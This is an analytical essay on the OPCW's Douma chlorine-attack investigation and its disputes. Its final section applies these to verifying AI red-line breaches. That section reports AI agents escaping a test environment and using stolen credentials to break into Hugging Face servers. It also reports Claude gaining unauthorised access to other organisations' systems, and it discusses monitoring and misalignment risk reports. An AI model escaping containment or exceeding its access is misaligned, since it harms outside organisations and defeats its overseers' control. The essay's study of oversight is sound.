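The Mechanism is also the best answer to the claim that all the findings are unreliable. The Trench's *Sanctioning Syria* describes its work as essentially a peer review of the FFM's reports that corrected some findings and confirmed most. The Working Group instead took those corrections as evidence that the findings were unreliable. It pointed out that the FFM's report on Khan Shaykhun didn't mention that hospitals had recorded at least 100 patients as arriving too early to have been victims of the attack, which the Mechanism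 later noticed. That was a real omission, but the Mechanism knew about it and still blamed Syria. A better objection is that the Mechanism never reviewed the FFM's work on Ltamenah, Saraqib or Douma, because it closed in November 2017.

Misconduct in one investigation is a fair reason to look harder at the same organisation's other investigations, particularly when the same managers were in charge. It would justify rechecking the reports on Ltamenah and Saraqib, but not assuming they were false.

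The OPCW's defenders also used the weakness of the case for staging to dismiss Henderson's question about why the on-site team had no chance to review the report, which was a separate issue. At the January meeting, 22 delegations spoke, and several refused to discuss the Douma investigation at all, calling the subject part of a "disinformation campaign".

### Did the Conference exceed its powers?

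Russia objected on legal grounds on 27 June 2018, the day the Conference assigned attribution to the Technical Secretariat and almost 11 months before the first leak. McLeish's *Chemical weapons* quotes its delegate as saying that only the Security Council could take coercive measures against states and that attribution was "one of the most important elements of that competency". Iran argued that the Convention gave neither the Director-General nor the Secretariat any right to assign responsibility. Opponents also argued that governments would first have to amend the Convention, which is much harder than winning a vote at the Conference.

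Supporters replied that the existing treaty covered attribution. The IIT's Douma report cites paragraph 20 of Article VIII, under which the Conference oversees implementation, acts to promote the treaty's purpose and reviews compliance. The Conference can hardly review compliance with a ban on use without asking who used the weapon. The Convention's Verification Annex also requires inspectors investigating alleged use to report anything that might help identify the origin of the weapons, and the 2018 decision uses similar wording.

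Russia's argument is weakest where it treats attribution as coercion, because the IIT reports facts and cannot punish anybody. The argument is stronger on precedent, because the Security Council had set up the previous attribution body, and the Convention nowhere expressly tells the Secretariat to name perpetrators. Lawyers have also discussed the objection, including Orakhelashvili (2020) in *The Attribution Decision Adopted by the opcw's Conference of States Parties*, an article on the decision's legality. The supporters' reading seems better, because the treaty gives the Conference broad powers. The decision also won well over the required two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, though that vote could not have made it lawful if the Conference had lacked the power to take it.

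The leaks had no bearing on this dispute. According to McLeish's *Chemical arms control and disarmament*, Syria told the OPCW on 23 April 2019 that it would not give the IIT's coordinator a visa. Henderson's assessment became public three weeks later. Russia was still making the same legal argument at the Executive Council's 110th session. TASS's *OPCW has no right to identify users of chemical weapons* reports that Russia's representative said any attribution mechanism in the OPCW "goes beyond the mandate of the Convention".

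### The critics who asked for a hearing

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first Director-General. Member states voted 48 to 7 to dismiss him in 2002, after the United States threatened to cut off its funding, then 22% of the budget. The United States accused him of bad management. Bustani said the real reason was his talks with Iraq about joining the Convention, which would have weakened the American case for war. A tribunal later awarded him substantial compensation, as al-bab recounts. He therefore had a personal grievance and first-hand experience of how a powerful member could pressure the organisation.

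Russia invited him to brief the Security Council on 5 October 2020. The United States and the Council's five European members objected that he had left the OPCW more than a decade before the Council took up Syria's chemical weapons (Security Council Report, 2020). In a procedural vote, only China, Russia and South Africa supported him, while six members voted against and six abstained, according to the United Nations summary. The Courage Foundation reports that the Council heard his statement anyway. Allen complained on Britain's behalf, in *Addressing chemical weapons use in Syria and non-compliance of Security Council resolutions*, that Russia, which held the presidency, had ignored the vote.

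In the statement, which Maté quotes, Bustani said that the two inspectors did not insist they were right and only wanted "a fair hearing". The Western objection was accurate, since Bustani knew nothing first-hand about Douma, but he was speaking about how the OPCW should treat its inspectors, which a former head of the organisation is qualified to do. The Convention allows inspectors to attach differing observations to an inspection report. It is debatable whether that rule applied to the FFM, which worked under its own terms of reference, but the OPCW could have followed it voluntarily.

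In March 2021 Bustani, Falk and Hans von Sponeck, a former senior UN official, launched the Berlin Group 21 and a "Statement of Concern", which five former OPCW officials signed. The signatories asked Director-General Arias for a "transparent and neutral forum" where all the investigators could be heard, and for a fully objective scientific investigation. Von Sponeck says that when he posted the statement to Arias, it came back unopened and marked "return to sender". If so, the OPCW sent back a request it could easily have acknowledged.

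The group described itself as independent, but emails from Paul McKeigue, a co-founder of the Working Group, soon cast doubt on that. McKeigue had been writing to "Ivan", whom he took for a Russian intelligence officer. Ivan actually worked for the Commission for International Justice and Accountability, an organisation that documents abuses in Syria and that McKeigue was investigating. Bellingcat's *Berlin Group 21, 'Ivan's' Emails and Chemical Weapons Conspiracy Theories* (2021) reports that McKeigue told Ivan his colleague Piers Robinson had coordinated the initiative but thought it best "to stay behind the scenes". On 4 March, a week before the group's website was registered, McKeigue wrote that "we are arranging media coverage for this".

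McKeigue later said he had embellished the emails, and both the Commission and Bellingcat had reasons to want the Working Group exposed. But some of the story has other sources. Von Sponeck told Bellingcat that Robinson had helped to find signatories and had answered his questions about Syria. Robinson confirmed that he had looked at drafts and had access to the website, but said he had acted in a personal capacity and had not written the statement. These accounts show that a prominent advocate of the staging theory quietly helped with a statement that asked only for openness, but they do not prove that the group was a front.

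Some signatories had little interest in that theory. Lord West, a former head of the Royal Navy, told Bellingcat that any doubt about the OPCW's work should be examined carefully. He had not known that the IIT was already re-examining Douma, and approved when he heard. Von Sponeck said he was upset that the Final Report did not mention the team's disagreements, but he had not known that Whelan had agreed to the Interim Report in writing.

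In its Douma report, the OPCW's IIT wrote that some of the public statements, purported assessments and media reports on the attack "appeared, at times, as attempts to spread disinformation". This fairly describes some of the material, such as the claims based on witnesses whom Syria had coerced. But the IIT named nobody, so readers cannot tell whether it also meant Henderson's assessment or Bustani's appeal, neither of which deserves the label. The IIT handled the substance of the claims better, by testing the main versions of the theory that the attack was staged.

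### How secrecy helped the leakers

Whoever leaks a file can choose which pages to release and when. The OPCW could not reply by publishing the rest, because it had promised to protect some of that material, including witness statements.

This mattered most for the leaked draft of June 2018. Anyone could compare it with the Final Report and see that the German toxicologists' doubts were missing. The evidence and expert advice that the FFM gathered in between might have justified the changes, but the public could not read it in full, so it was hard for outsiders to tell an ordinary revision from a cover-up.

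The engineering studies caused a similar problem. According to Shulgin, Russia asked the OPCW to publish them, and the OPCW refused, to protect the three experts. Russia then said it wanted only the experts' reasoning, not their names. The OPCW refused again, citing confidentiality. Shulgin told the January meeting that Russia and other delegations had begun to suspect that "no examinations were conducted at all".

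That suspicion was almost certainly wrong, since the IIT later reviewed and summarised the studies. But in 2020 the OPCW could have disproved it only by releasing the material it had just declined to share. Russia's second request was also reasonable, whatever its motives, because disclosing an engineer's assumptions about concrete would not identify the engineer.

On 21 May 2019, eight days after the leak, the OPCW issued written answers to questions from Syria and Russia about the Final Report. Shulgin dismissed them as "mere formal replies", which was fair only to the answers that simply restated the FFM's conclusions. In February 2020 the OPCW published its findings on the two inspectors' conduct, including details about Henderson's job grade and his USB drive. It did not publish a detailed reply to his engineering analysis until January 2023, three years and eight months after the leak,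 and until then it had told the public more about his career than about why it thought he was wrong.

### What governments did

Governments' votes are the most direct measure of how the leaks affected them. The table shows five votes in the Conference, where every member has one vote. The first two took place before the leaks.

| Vote | Yes | No | Abstained | Yes as a share of yes and no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
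| June 2018: give the Secretariat the task of attribution | 82 | 24 | 26 | 77% |
| November 2018: budget for 2019 | 99 | 27 | 18 | 79% |
| November 2019: budget for 2020 | 106 | 19 | 17 | 85% |
| April 2021: suspend Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 34 | 85% |
| Late 2021: budget for 2022–23 | 102 | 12 | 18 | 89% |

The figures come from McLeish and The Trench, including The Trench's *OPCW*, a report on the late 2021 session. The budgets are relevant because they included money for the IIT, which is partly why Russia and China objected to them. The votes are an imperfect measure because some countries opposed a budget for spending too little on international cooperation.

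In the 41-member Executive Council, the budget for 2019 got 27 votes in October 2018, one short of the two-thirds it needed. A year later, after Henderson's assessment had leaked, the next budget passed with 30 votes, and only China, Iran and Russia voted against. The same three opposed the July 2020 decision that followed the first IIT report, according to Syriac Press (2020). By October 2019 the IIT had also received or been promised the full 1.3 million euros in voluntary funding it needed, all from the EU and Western governments.

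The campaign for a new debate on Douma persuaded hardly any governments. In November 2018, a Russian and Chinese proposal to review how the OPCW was carrying out the attribution decision received 30 votes. When Syria proposed an open debate on Douma a year later, al-bab counted six other countries in support: Russia, China, Iran, Venezuela, Belarus and Nicaragua. All seven had voted against the attribution decision in 2018.

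The Trench compared each country's position on suspending Syria's rights in April 2021 with its position in the June 2018 vote. No country went from yes to no. Botswana and the Philippines went from no to yes, and eight others, including India and South Africa, went from no to abstaining. Of the 15 countries that voted against the suspension, ten had also voted no in 2018, Pakistan had abstained, and Armenia, Kyrgyzstan, Palestine and Zimbabwe had not voted.

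If the leaks reduced support for the OPCW, they most likely did so among the six countries that moved from yes to abstaining: Malawi, Mexico, Nigeria, Oman, Tunisia and the United Arab Emirates. Tunisia had also abstained on whether to hear Bustani. But the vote counts don't show why countries voted as they did, and some may have abstained because suspending a member is a harsher step than setting up an investigation. By then the OPCW had also published two reports blaming Syria, which may have won over some governments and hidden losses caused by the leaks.

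Brazil moved in the opposite direction. It had abstained in 2018 and voted to suspend Syria in April 2021, weeks after Bustani, its former ambassador, launched the Statement of Concern. According to Maté, Brazil told a UN meeting in March 2023 that it supported accountability for how the OPCW handled Douma, and criticised the IIT's treatment of the issue. Brazil had changed presidents that January, so the shift may have reflected its foreign policy more than new evidence.

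The Trench's conclusion that a majority in every region supported the suspension is true only if abstentions are left out. Among African members, 11 voted yes, one voted no and 16 abstained. In Asia, 16 voted yes and 16 abstained. Fewer than half of all members, 87, voted in favour. The Trench also warns that countries in the global South may stop taking sides if they come to see these disputes as a contest between Russia and the West.

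Russia exploited this. At a Security Council meeting after the suspension, a speaker defending Russia's position said that only six Western states had voted for the suspension and that the rest had opposed it or abstained, according to the United Nations summary. That count makes sense only if it covers just the Security Council's 15 members. Russia and China had already boycotted a May 2020 Council meeting on the first IIT report, according to *Russia, China Skip Syrian Chemical Weapons Meeting* (Masterson, 2020). Syria dismissed the IIT's next report, on Saraqib, as "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

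The leaks may have done more damage among newspaper readers and on social media than among diplomats, and these votes don't measure public opinion. The deepest division within the OPCW began before the leaks. The treaty's five-yearly Review Conference failed to agree on a final report in 2018, largely because of Syria. It failed again in 2023, when, according to SIPRI, governments repeated positions on Syria and the IIT that they had expressed many times.

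## Can a finding based on withheld evidence be checked later?

Outsiders who cannot see the Douma file today may still learn later whether the OPCW read it correctly. A court could receive the file and let defence lawyers challenge it. Investigators could reach buildings and people that were off limits before. The accused government's records could become available. By December 2026 Assad had been out of power for two years, and the OPCW had new access to Syria and tens of thousands of government documents. It had not publicly used any of this to re-examine Douma.

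### From the OPCW to a courtroom

A criminal trial would be the hardest test of such a finding, because a defence lawyer could question witnesses and experts whose names the public doesn't know. The IIT transfers its evidence to the IIIM, which shares it with prosecutors, but judges see it only if a prosecutor brings a case.

The OPCW has not disclosed how much of its Douma file it has transferred to the IIIM. The fifth IIT report, published in January 2026, stated that the team would give the IIIM its information on that case. Two months later, in the OPCW's *Progress in the Implementation of Decision C-SS-4/DEC.3* (2026), the Director-General reported that staff were still reviewing evidence for "potential transfer", but did not say how much they had already sent or which attacks it concerned.

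Transfers also depend on what each witness agreed to. A nurse may have agreed to talk to the IIT but not to let it share her name. Prosecutors could still use her statement as a lead, but courts are reluctant to convict on the word of someone the defence cannot identify.

The best-known criminal case over chemical weapons in Syria is a French one that also concerns Douma, but it covers attacks more than four years before the chlorine attack. French judges are investigating attacks on Adra and Douma on 4–5 August 2013 and on Eastern Ghouta on 21 August 2013. They found enough evidence to issue warrants for four senior officials, including Assad and his brother, according to Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on French Investigation of Syria's President Assad*.

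The Open Society Justice Initiative's *4 July 2025 Hearing before the Cour de cassation (French Supreme Court)* (2025) explains the dispute that followed over whether a sitting president is immune from another country's courts. The Cour de cassation annulled Assad's warrant on 25 July 2025 because he was still president when the judges issued it in November 2023, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *One step forward and one step back in the pursuit of justice* (2025). He had since lost office, and magistrates issued a new warrant that summer, according to *Assad targeted by new French arrest warrant*. He lives in exile in Russia, so he is unlikely to appear in a French court.

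How much OPCW material the French judges have is not public. Their case cannot test the IIT's work on the 2018 attack because it concerns the 2013 attacks, which took place before the FFM existed and which the IIT has not investigated. In March 2026 a group of 40 countries and the EU noted that proceedings over chemical weapons were under way in several of them, but *International Partnership against impunity for the use of chemical weapons* (France's Foreign Ministry, 2026) does not identify the cases. No prosecutor is publicly known to have charged anybody over the attack of 7 April 2018.

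Even a trial might not settle the main question, because a court decides whether a particular defendant is guilty. It could acquit a commander for lack of proof that he gave an order, even if it had no doubt that a helicopter dropped the cylinders.

### The cylinders that no longer exist

In 2018 Syria said it was storing the two Douma cylinders for an investigation. In July 2021 it told the OPCW that Israeli missiles had destroyed them a month earlier, in a strike on al-Nasiriyah, an underground former chemical weapons factory. The OPCW sent three letters asking about the damage to the site and had received no answer by September, according to Al-Bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021).

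The story may be true, since Israel often bombed Syrian military sites. But the loss is odd if Syria believed its own claim that rebels had carried the cylinders upstairs. The cylinders would then have been its best evidence, and it could have let the OPCW keep them safe in The Hague.

Photographs, measurements and samples from 2018 survive, but investigators can no longer re-examine the cylinders to answer a new question or run a better test. The IIT's later work on another cylinder shows how valuable re-examination can be.

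### What became available after Assad fell

Syria's new government promised the OPCW full access. The table shows whether each development since then bears on Douma, the wider pattern of chemical attacks, or neither.

| Date | Development | Bears on |
|---|---|---|
| From December 2024 | Medics from Douma explain to journalists why they denied the attack | Douma |
| February 2025 | An IIT member enters Syria for the first time, for meetings in Damascus | Neither |
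| January 2026 | The IIT issues its fifth report, on Kafr Zeita | The pattern |
| March 2026 | The OPCW corrects the fifth report | Neither |
| May 2026 | The OPCW reports finding undeclared bombs and rockets | Neither |
| July 2026 | Syria regains its voting rights | Neither |
| October 2026 | A Syrian official reports the handover of about 100,000 documents | The pattern, and possibly Douma |

So far, the new public evidence about Douma itself has come from journalists, not from the OPCW.

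### What an old cylinder could still reveal

The fifth report concerns an attack on a valley outside Kafr Zeita, a town north of Hama, on 1 October 2016. The IIT concluded that a Syrian helicopter dropped a chlorine cylinder there, injuring 35 named people and killing nobody. The FFM obtained the cylinder in April 2017, and the OPCW has kept it on its own premises ever since. The six months before the OPCW had custody are a weakness, but since then no government has been able to move or lose the cylinder.

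In October 2024, eight years after the attack, the IIT took 12 new samples from it:

- **Rust:** The rust on the neck contained seven times as much chloride as the rust on the body, as one would expect if chlorine had streamed out of the top.
- **Paint:** Research for the IIT had found that reactive chlorine leaves a particular chlorinated fatty acid in this type of yellow paint. The neck had 21 times as much of it as the body.
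- **Brass:** The broken valve had lost the zinc near its surface, leaving almost pure copper. The OPCW attributes this to chlorine gas and rules out other forms of reactive chlorine, which include bleach.

The brass test would have been especially useful for Douma, where bleach was the main alternative explanation for the chemical findings. The valve at Location 2 had also broken off, so the neck of that cylinder may have held a similar remnant.

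Having the cylinder also let the IIT measure its wall, which was about 6 millimetres thick, although the stamp on it said 3.05. An engineer who trusted the stamp would have underestimated the force needed to dent the cylinder. Nobody can now remeasure the Douma cylinders to settle a point like this.

The IIT had taken all these samples before Assad fell. Some of the strongest evidence in the fifth report therefore came from an object in the OPCW's own store and did not depend on the new government.

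The March 2026 correction concerned the other markings on the cylinder, which identified it as a chlorine container made in China in 2001. The OPCW added a note that gas cylinders have many uses and that the markings were included only as a description, not to indicate the cylinder's origin or contents. It gave no reason for the change. The note is hard to reconcile with the report, in which the IIT cites the markings as one sign that the cylinder held chlorine. The chemical tests are enough to establish that it held chlorine, even without the markings.

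### Does Kafr Zeita strengthen the case on Douma?

The Kafr Zeita cylinder had a frame with three tail fins, like those later found at Ltamenah, Saraqib and Douma. According to the IIT, the Kafr Zeita attack was the first to use that design. The team argues that a forger in 2016 would have copied weapons Syrian forces had already used, and could not have guessed which design they would adopt next.

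The argument works for Kafr Zeita but not for Douma. By April 2018 the frames had been found after three earlier attacks, so a forger could have copied one. The argument also depends on Syrian forces having carried out the later attacks. Someone who thinks rebels staged all four would expect them to reuse their own design. That theory is far-fetched, because it requires cooperation between rebels in separate parts of the country, including the besieged enclave around Douma. Still, the argument from design will not persuade a reader who also rejects the earlier findings.

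The fifth report does little to settle the dispute over how low Syrian helicopters flew. The IIT estimated that the Kafr Zeita cylinder hit the ground at 120 m/s. Its simulations put the drop height at more than 550 metres if the helicopter was near its top speed, and more than 800 metres if it was flying very slowly. The IIT gives no maximum height for a helicopter, so these figures are consistent with Russia's claim that crews stayed above 2,000 metres over towns.

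The new government's documents may help with one weak point in the Douma report, the link between the helicopters and the Tiger Forces, for which the IIT relied largely on unnamed sources. For Kafr Zeita, the IIT writes that "primary documentation" and at least one witness's account are consistent with the air force having put several helicopters at Hama under the Tiger Forces' control. This makes a similar arrangement at Dumayr in 2018 easier to believe.

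But the OPCW has not published the documentation or said what it contains. Assad's fall has not made the OPCW much more open, even where secrecy serves little purpose. In the fifth report, for example, it blacked out Assad's name in the sentence saying that he fled the country.

### The flight missing from the logs

Checks against the accused state's own records have so far had mixed results. The flight logs have no entry for the Kafr Zeita attack, which the IIT suggests may be because the old government left chemical missions out.

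That explanation is plausible, since a government that denied having chemical weapons would have good reason not to record their use. But investigators would surely have cited a matching entry as support, so the lack of one should count at least a little against the finding. Otherwise the logs could only confirm what the IIT already believed.

The OPCW could test the explanation by checking the logs against helicopter flights that satellite images or other records confirm. If the logs reliably include ordinary missions and only the suspected chemical ones are missing, the gap would be evidence of concealment. If many ordinary flights are missing too, the logs are simply incomplete.

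Investigators could apply the same method to the take-offs observers recorded at Dumayr on the day of the Douma attack. If the base's logs survive and match most of the recorded times, the observers' records would deserve much more trust, even if the logs omit the flight that dropped the cylinders.

### Documents, weapons and votes

In January 2026 the Syrian authorities handed over 34 sealed boxes containing more than 50,000 pages, which experts were analysing when the OPCW (2026) reported on them that spring. The figure in the state news agency story *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime's chemical program* (Jeles, 2026) comes from Nidal Sheikhani, who heads a centre that documents chemical attacks in Syria. He claims the documents cover the production and transport of chemicals and the people who ordered attacks.

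If he is right, the papers could help show who ordered the Douma attack, which the IIT never established. However, no document about Douma has become public.

Official Syrian figures also need checking. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Pledges Full Cooperation With OPCW* reports that Katoub, a Syrian representative, counted 23 suspected sites inspected and over 30 samples collected since Assad's fall. The OPCW later reported 20 sites and 19 samples. The two may have counted different things.

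Over 100 locations may have been involved in the chemical weapons programme, and the search has been slow. In March 2026 a UN briefer told the Security Council that further visits were on hold because of conflict in the region, according to Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). By late May inspectors had found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and thousands of pages of documents, according to an AFP story in Space War.

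The discoveries show that Assad's government hid weapons from the OPCW, which makes its other denials less credible. They do not help establish who attacked Location 2. The published descriptions mention bombs and rockets but no chlorine cylinders with fins.

The return of Syria's rights is even less relevant, because the member states were judging how the new government behaved rather than whether the IIT had been right about the old one. They suspended the rights in 2021, and the suspension was to last until they decided that Syria had fully declared its weapons and facilities, according to the Oman Observer. They restored the rights in July 2026, while the search for undeclared sites was still going on. L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* reports that they cited "a significant change in circumstances".

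### The new government's interest

Syria's present leaders have a stake in the evidence they supply. They came to power by overthrowing Assad, and President Ahmed al-Sharaa once commanded one of the armed groups fighting him. Proof that rebels had staged Douma would embarrass them. They also had a diplomatic reason to cooperate, because Katoub was pressing for the return of Syria's rights while OPCW teams were working in the country.

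According to Sheikhani, the authorities have also given the OPCW lists of witnesses that the IIT had requested. Under Assad, the IIT could not safely approach many people in government territory. Those people can now talk, but anyone who wants to deny that Assad's forces used chlorine may now be afraid to say so.

The flight logs make the documents somewhat more credible. A government forging or selecting records to incriminate Assad would have had little reason to hand over logs that lacked the flight investigators were looking for.

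Russia objects to the new material for another reason. In *Statement by Permanent Representative Vassily Nebenzia at a UNSC Briefing*, its UN ambassador argued that nobody could guarantee the chain of custody, because armed groups had repeatedly taken over parts of Syria and airstrikes had wrecked many sites. This concern is fair for loose papers from a bombed building, but it matters less for records that investigators can compare with satellite images or with copies kept elsewhere. Russia also has an interest in the outcome, because it is Assad's ally and host and its forces shared the base at Dumayr.

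### Has anyone reopened the Douma file?

There is no public sign that anyone has since checked the Douma finding. In March 2026 the OPCW (2026) still listed the Douma report among the four in which the IIT had held Syria's armed forces responsible. In December 2025 it had asked Syria's new government for information on the attacks remaining from the IIT's original list, but the IIT had already completed its Douma investigation. The FFM is preparing a report on 16 other incidents.

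After Assad's fall, Nebenzia repeated that the Douma report involved "forgery", but he did not ask the OPCW to reopen the case. He called attempts to start new inspections unjustified and urged the Secretariat to analyse the material it already had. That material includes the three engineering studies Russia had asked to see years earlier, but he did not renew the request. Nobody else is publicly known to have asked for them since Assad fell.

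A new visit to Douma could still be useful if nobody has repaired or demolished the two buildings. Engineers could test the strength of the concrete and look for a dent in the bedroom floor at Location 4. They could also climb up to the broken wall above the terrace at Location 2, which the FFM saw only from a distance. The OPCW could ask its original witnesses whether it may now publish their names or statements. It could release the original engineers' assumptions and calculations without going to Syria.

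## What does the Douma case imply for findings that an AI red line was crossed?

If an international body concluded that a developer had crossed an AI red line agreed by governments, it might be no freer to publish its evidence than the IIT was. Test results could serve as instructions for a cyberattack. A model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, are among a company's most valuable secrets, and its logs may hold customers' data. The person who reported the developer may be an engineer who would lose their job if the company identified them.

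The Douma case suggests some ways that a body that decides whether an AI red line was crossed could go wrong. But any lessons for AI are inferred from a single investigation of an old kind of weapon, and they are untested because no treaty yet has a body that makes such findings.

### How AI evidence differs from chemical evidence

| | Chemical attack | AI breach |
|---|---|---|
| How long evidence lasts | Chlorine disappears within hours, though wood and metal keep traces | Files last indefinitely unless somebody deletes or changes them |
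| Copies | Inspectors have to divide a sample | Every copy is identical to the original |
| Who holds it | Whoever controls the site, plus witnesses who carried something away | Mostly the developer, and sometimes its cloud provider |
| Who tests it | Laboratories that the OPCW has approved | Developers, government institutes and nonprofits, with no common approval scheme |
| What they look for | Known compounds, with control samples as a check | Behaviour for which there is often no settled test |
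| Whether the object changes | A cylinder rusts or goes missing | A stored model stays the same, but the developer can change the one in use at any time |

Some of these differences help the investigator. If the evidence from the Douma cylinders had been digital, the OPCW could have kept exact copies in The Hague, and a missile strike in Syria would not have destroyed it.

The drawback is that a forged file can look exactly like a genuine one. A log entry has no physical traces like the rust on a cylinder's neck. The usual protection is a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. A developer can chain its log entries by computing each hash from the new entry and the previous hash, so that changing an early entry changes every later hash. If the developer gives the latest hash to an outsider every evening, it cannot later change that day's log without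 the change being detectable.

Hashes do not show whether a log was complete or truthful to begin with. Syria's flight records have no entry for the helicopter that the IIT says attacked Kafr Zeita, and hashing those records would have preserved the omission.

The bigger difficulty is that the accused usually holds the evidence, and even a cooperative company can miss some of it. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, it found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent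 cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, and found no further cases of similar severity.

To its credit, Anthropic reported its own mistake. But it found the missing transcripts only while preparing material for an outsider, and a company with something to hide could have left them out. The wider search also relied on one Claude model to judge the conduct of others. A treaty body would want to draw its own random sample from the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first scan did not flag.

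### Proposals to borrow from the OPCW, and objections

*Governing dual-use technologies*, a 2024 paper by Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, draws lessons for AI agreements from the OPCW and from nuclear, biological and export-control agreements. It compares each agreement's purpose, powers and governance, and what happened when countries did not comply.

The OPCW is an appealing template for AI oversight because AI, like chlorine, has both peaceful and harmful uses. An AI model that finds software flaws, for example, can help defenders as well as attackers. The OPCW also has nearly universal membership and a permanent staff of inspectors.

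However, the OPCW has two different jobs: checking the plants and stockpiles that countries declare, and investigating alleged attacks. An AI body that counted chips in declared data centres would be doing something like the first job. Determining whether somebody crossed a red line is closer to the second, which is the work that led to the Douma dispute.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI companies is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. Cotra was writing about outside evaluators, not the OPCW, but her objection applies here too. A designated laboratory knows what trichlorophenol is and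 how to detect it, while investigators of an AI breach may have no agreed way to measure what they are looking for.

The strength of the objection depends on how governments write the red line. Investigators can establish that an AI agent broke into a stranger's server much as they would for any other break-in, but would find it far harder to establish that a model is disposed to resist human control. Rules about observable acts would therefore be easier to enforce, but a body enforcing them could act only after somebody had crossed the line, which may be too late for the worst dangers.

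Cotra also notes that companies do not usually make structured claims that outsiders could cleanly verify. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, goes some way towards this by dividing its argument about misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) into eight numbered claims, for example that known misalignment is unlikely to do much harm. A reviewer can at least say which claim the evidence fails to support. But many of the claims use words such as "unlikely" and "low", so careful reviewers could disagree about whether the evidence supports them.

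Another objection is that outside evaluators may not be independent of the AI companies they evaluate. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared evaluators working inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees. Gyges argues that accounting rules would probably bar people with such ties from auditing the company.

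A treaty body would be better placed, since a developer could not end its mandate. But Bustani's removal as head of the OPCW shows that a powerful member can still pressure one. Independent experts could also be harder to find for AI. The IIT could ask a toxicologist who had never assessed Douma, whereas many of the people able to examine an advanced model have worked for one of its developers or know someone who works there.

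### Three disputes from the autumn of 2026

Companies and governments already ask the public to accept conclusions about AI without seeing all the evidence. Three recent disputes illustrate this, though none involves a finding that anyone breached a treaty.

The dispute closest to the OPCW's situation concerns Anthropic's August report, which rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that claim for METR using the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them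 to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

In this case, the hidden evidence made the informed readers less confident, so an organisation's secret material need not support its public conclusion. The review was a fairly limited check, however. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as "relatively lightweight", and it relied on a document that Anthropic had written about itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but did not, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions.

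METR had more access for its next assessment. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors.

Three weeks later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. The stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

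A companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is closer to a breach finding because it concerns a threshold. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), an article on a consultancy's website, reports that the public and private versions of the August report also described the speed-up differently. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence may have been accurate, but it sounded more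 certain than the evidence behind it. When a rule depends on a number, readers need to know how close the estimate is to the line and how uncertain it is, and a body that publishes only "above" or "below" leaves that out.

The second dispute is about insiders. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 9 October OpenAI said it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust".

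ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but was given no further details. He said talking to METR was his job. The three wrote that Balesni, who was working with other companies to keep AI systems possible to monitor, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

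OpenAI did not publicly explain what was wrong with Korbak's messages, so outsiders cannot tell whether he disclosed something he should not have. Henderson's USB drive is a reason not to assume that someone with a safety concern handled files properly. But if Korbak's account is right, OpenAI did not clearly explain to him what he had done wrong, and a tribunal set aside Whelan's punishment because of a similar failing. The dismissals could also discourage other employees, who will probably say less to an authorised investigator if they are unsure what they may disclose.

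In the third dispute, a government made the accusation. In September 2026, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that three US security agencies had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the United States, according to a November Reuters story, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

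The best evidence for such a charge would normally be the American companies' records of who opened accounts and what those users asked the models. Those companies would be the alleged victims and compete with the accused, so a neutral body would need access to their logs too. It would also have to connect the accounts to a particular company, which is difficult if somebody used a false name or a reseller. The IIT had a similar problem at Dumayr, where it was easier to show that helicopters took off than to show whose they were.

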